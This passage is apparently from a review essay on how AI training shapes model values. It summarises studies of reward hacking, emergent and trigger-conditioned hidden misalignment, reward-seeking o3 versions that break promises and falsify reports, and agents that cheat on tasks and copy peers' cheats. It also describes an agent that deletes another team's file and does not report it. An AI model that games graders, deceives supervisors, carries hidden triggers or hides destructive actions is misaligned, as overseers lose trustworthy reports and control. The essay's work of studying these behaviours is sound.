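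They then tried to give the model the same reassurance in advance. Before the training on flawed tasks, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and repair weaknesses. Afterwards, its answers described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour and defended this view in debate. But after learning to cheat, models trained this way behaved worse than those that had not been trained on the documents, contrary to what common sense about people and earlier research on models had suggested.

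On a combined measure of bad behaviour, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in the first group less than 1% of the time, because only one of the 126 ways to choose four runs from nine picks the top four.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad behaviour rather than breaking it. New links were easier to create. When documents associated reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat took on those views. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models could adopt different values from identical examples of good behaviour if they were first trained on different documents about the principles behind it.

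Researchers disagree on how reliable inoculation is. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

### Broad changes without any reward

Some of the strongest evidence about how narrow training can change a model's character comes from training without reward. Betley's models, which turned malicious after training on insecure code, learned only by predicting the text of the examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not produce it, so the change came from the content of the examples rather than from training on code as such.

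It appeared consistently in only 2 of the 12 open-weight models tested in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), and larger models showed it more than smaller ones. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, and stopping training early prevented it while keeping an average of 93% of their performance on the task. However, a developer who does not know that the examples are harmful might have no reason to stop early.

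Learning from reward may strengthen the effect. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites experiments in which GRPO, with a language model as the judge, produced more misalignment than the same amount of training on examples. This required a short period of preliminary training. The paper also cites a study in which models became misaligned after learning from examples of cheating that contained nothing else harmful.

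Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment can be hidden. They trained models on recipes that were ordinary except for the fish recipes, which all contained something poisonous and made up to 30% of the total. The models never gave a misaligned answer to general questions. But GPT-4o trained on data with 20% fish recipes gave one 8.7% of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

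They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the instructions asked it to format its answers like the code examples, the rate was 25%. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the effect.

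Dubiński and colleagues also showed that GPT-4.1 trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes misbehaves when a new question mentions an educational purpose. This weakens Betley's seemingly reassuring finding that models trained on those examples did not become broadly malicious. Instructions that resembled inoculation prompts could similarly trigger bad behaviour, even if the instructions meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning, or when the training examples included reasoning.

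These results seem to fit shard theory's prediction that a value will be strongest in situations like the ones where it formed. But shard theory explains that pattern by reward, and these models learned from examples without reward. Context-dependence may be common in networks that learn from mixed data, whatever the training rule. If so, finding context-dependence in both people and language models is weak evidence that they acquire values by the same process.

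### Do language models pursue reward itself?

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a model is trying to do what its developers intended or to get a good score, because both aims usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety research company Apollo Research, separated the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader, the program that scores their answers in training.

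Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the models had no example to imitate. If each copy wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, that was evidence of what the researchers call reward-seeking.

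The documents needed to mention both the grader's preference and the users'. A model that read only about the grader's might assume that users wanted the same thing, and follow the grader's preference to please users.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points during reinforcement learning and had received no safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others had read the opposite.

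| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore much more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it did not. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

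For the tests of programming style, the team measured the effect in log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move:

gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

p₁ is how often a model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style, and p₂ is how often it uses it when it believes the grader prefers the alternative. For the promises, the formula gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

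Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap grew during training whenever the documents set the grader against someone else. It changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, or set either group against an invented European law. The models had therefore become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

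Reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained two open-weight models to cheat on programming tests. In gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted how often the model used one programming style by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, so learning to cheat had apparently taught them something more general about pleasing graders.

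This is the best evidence so far against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce reward-seeking on its own. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Their definition covers models that want the grader's approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and it doesn't require a model to want the reward signal itself, as a wireheading agent would.

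In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their own documents to work, and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

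But evidence from inside other models suggests that o3 is not unique. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's internal representations distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from other tasks, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

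Shard theory could explain these results after the fact. The o3 versions mentioned graders in about 30% of their written reasoning on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. If they also did so in training, reward could have strengthened those thoughts just as it strengthened the baby's thoughts about juice. But the theory would then fit both reward-seeking and its absence, depending on what the model thought about.

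Højmark and colleagues had a more specific reason, from machine learning, to expect reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward is useful in almost every training task, so more training should favour it. A comparison with people could have led to the same prediction or the opposite one, depending on whether it started from students who learn what examiners like or from friendship.

### Do models have stable preferences?

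Another way to find out what a model cares about is to ask it to choose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave language models many choices between possible outcomes and checked whether their answers fitted a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. No such function exists for a model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

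The researchers also tested whether the models treated uncertain outcomes consistently. If a model's utility is 10 for one outcome and 0 for another, it should value a 50% chance of each at 5. They found that more capable models made more coherent choices, and concluded that these models were forming value systems their developers had not designed.

Coherent answers are some evidence of values, since random answers would not fit a utility function. But a model could answer consistently just by predicting what a certain kind of person would say, without acting to bring about any of the outcomes it favored. Forcing a choice also produces a ranking even if the model is indifferent. Ariba Khan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed with the format of the questions, which suggests that some apparent preferences are artifacts of the test.

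The coin experiment by Marks and colleagues partly addresses this objection, because Claude's preferences affected what it wrote even when nobody had asked it to choose. But the effect was on a few words of text rather than a long task. None of this evidence depends on how the models learned. For example, a model trained only to predict text might give coherent answers because the people who wrote the text had coherent preferences.

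### Why some models cheat more than others

If a shared learning rule largely determined what models pursue, models trained in similar ways should behave similarly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a relevant comparison of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company used 25 scenarios and ran each version five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

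The results for 20 models, some of which appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, differ enormously.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Google may have used different training rules for different models, but it seems more likely that the models differ in their reward functions, training tasks, size and safety training. The comparison cannot separate these influences, but it shows that we can predict very little about how often a model will cheat just from knowing that it learned from reward.

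In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports cheating in every capability evaluation it examined. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and researchers attributed the differences in cheating to how developers had trained and aligned the models. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, fewer than half of their replies said it was wrong.

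A cheating rate does not measure values directly. A model may cheat because it misunderstands what the user wants, or be honest only because it does not notice the loophole. It may also behave well because it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 treat a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and side with the user for that reason.

The same model can also cheat at very different rates depending on what it sees its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated.

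Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents copied it. Seeing a successful cheat also influenced what agents did on a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

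People also copy each other's cheating, but the explanation is simpler for a language model. It learned in pretraining to continue text in keeping with what came before, and more cheating is a likely continuation of a record full of cheating. The agents might also have inferred from an accepted cheat that cheating was allowed, but that would not explain why they copied rejected cheats.
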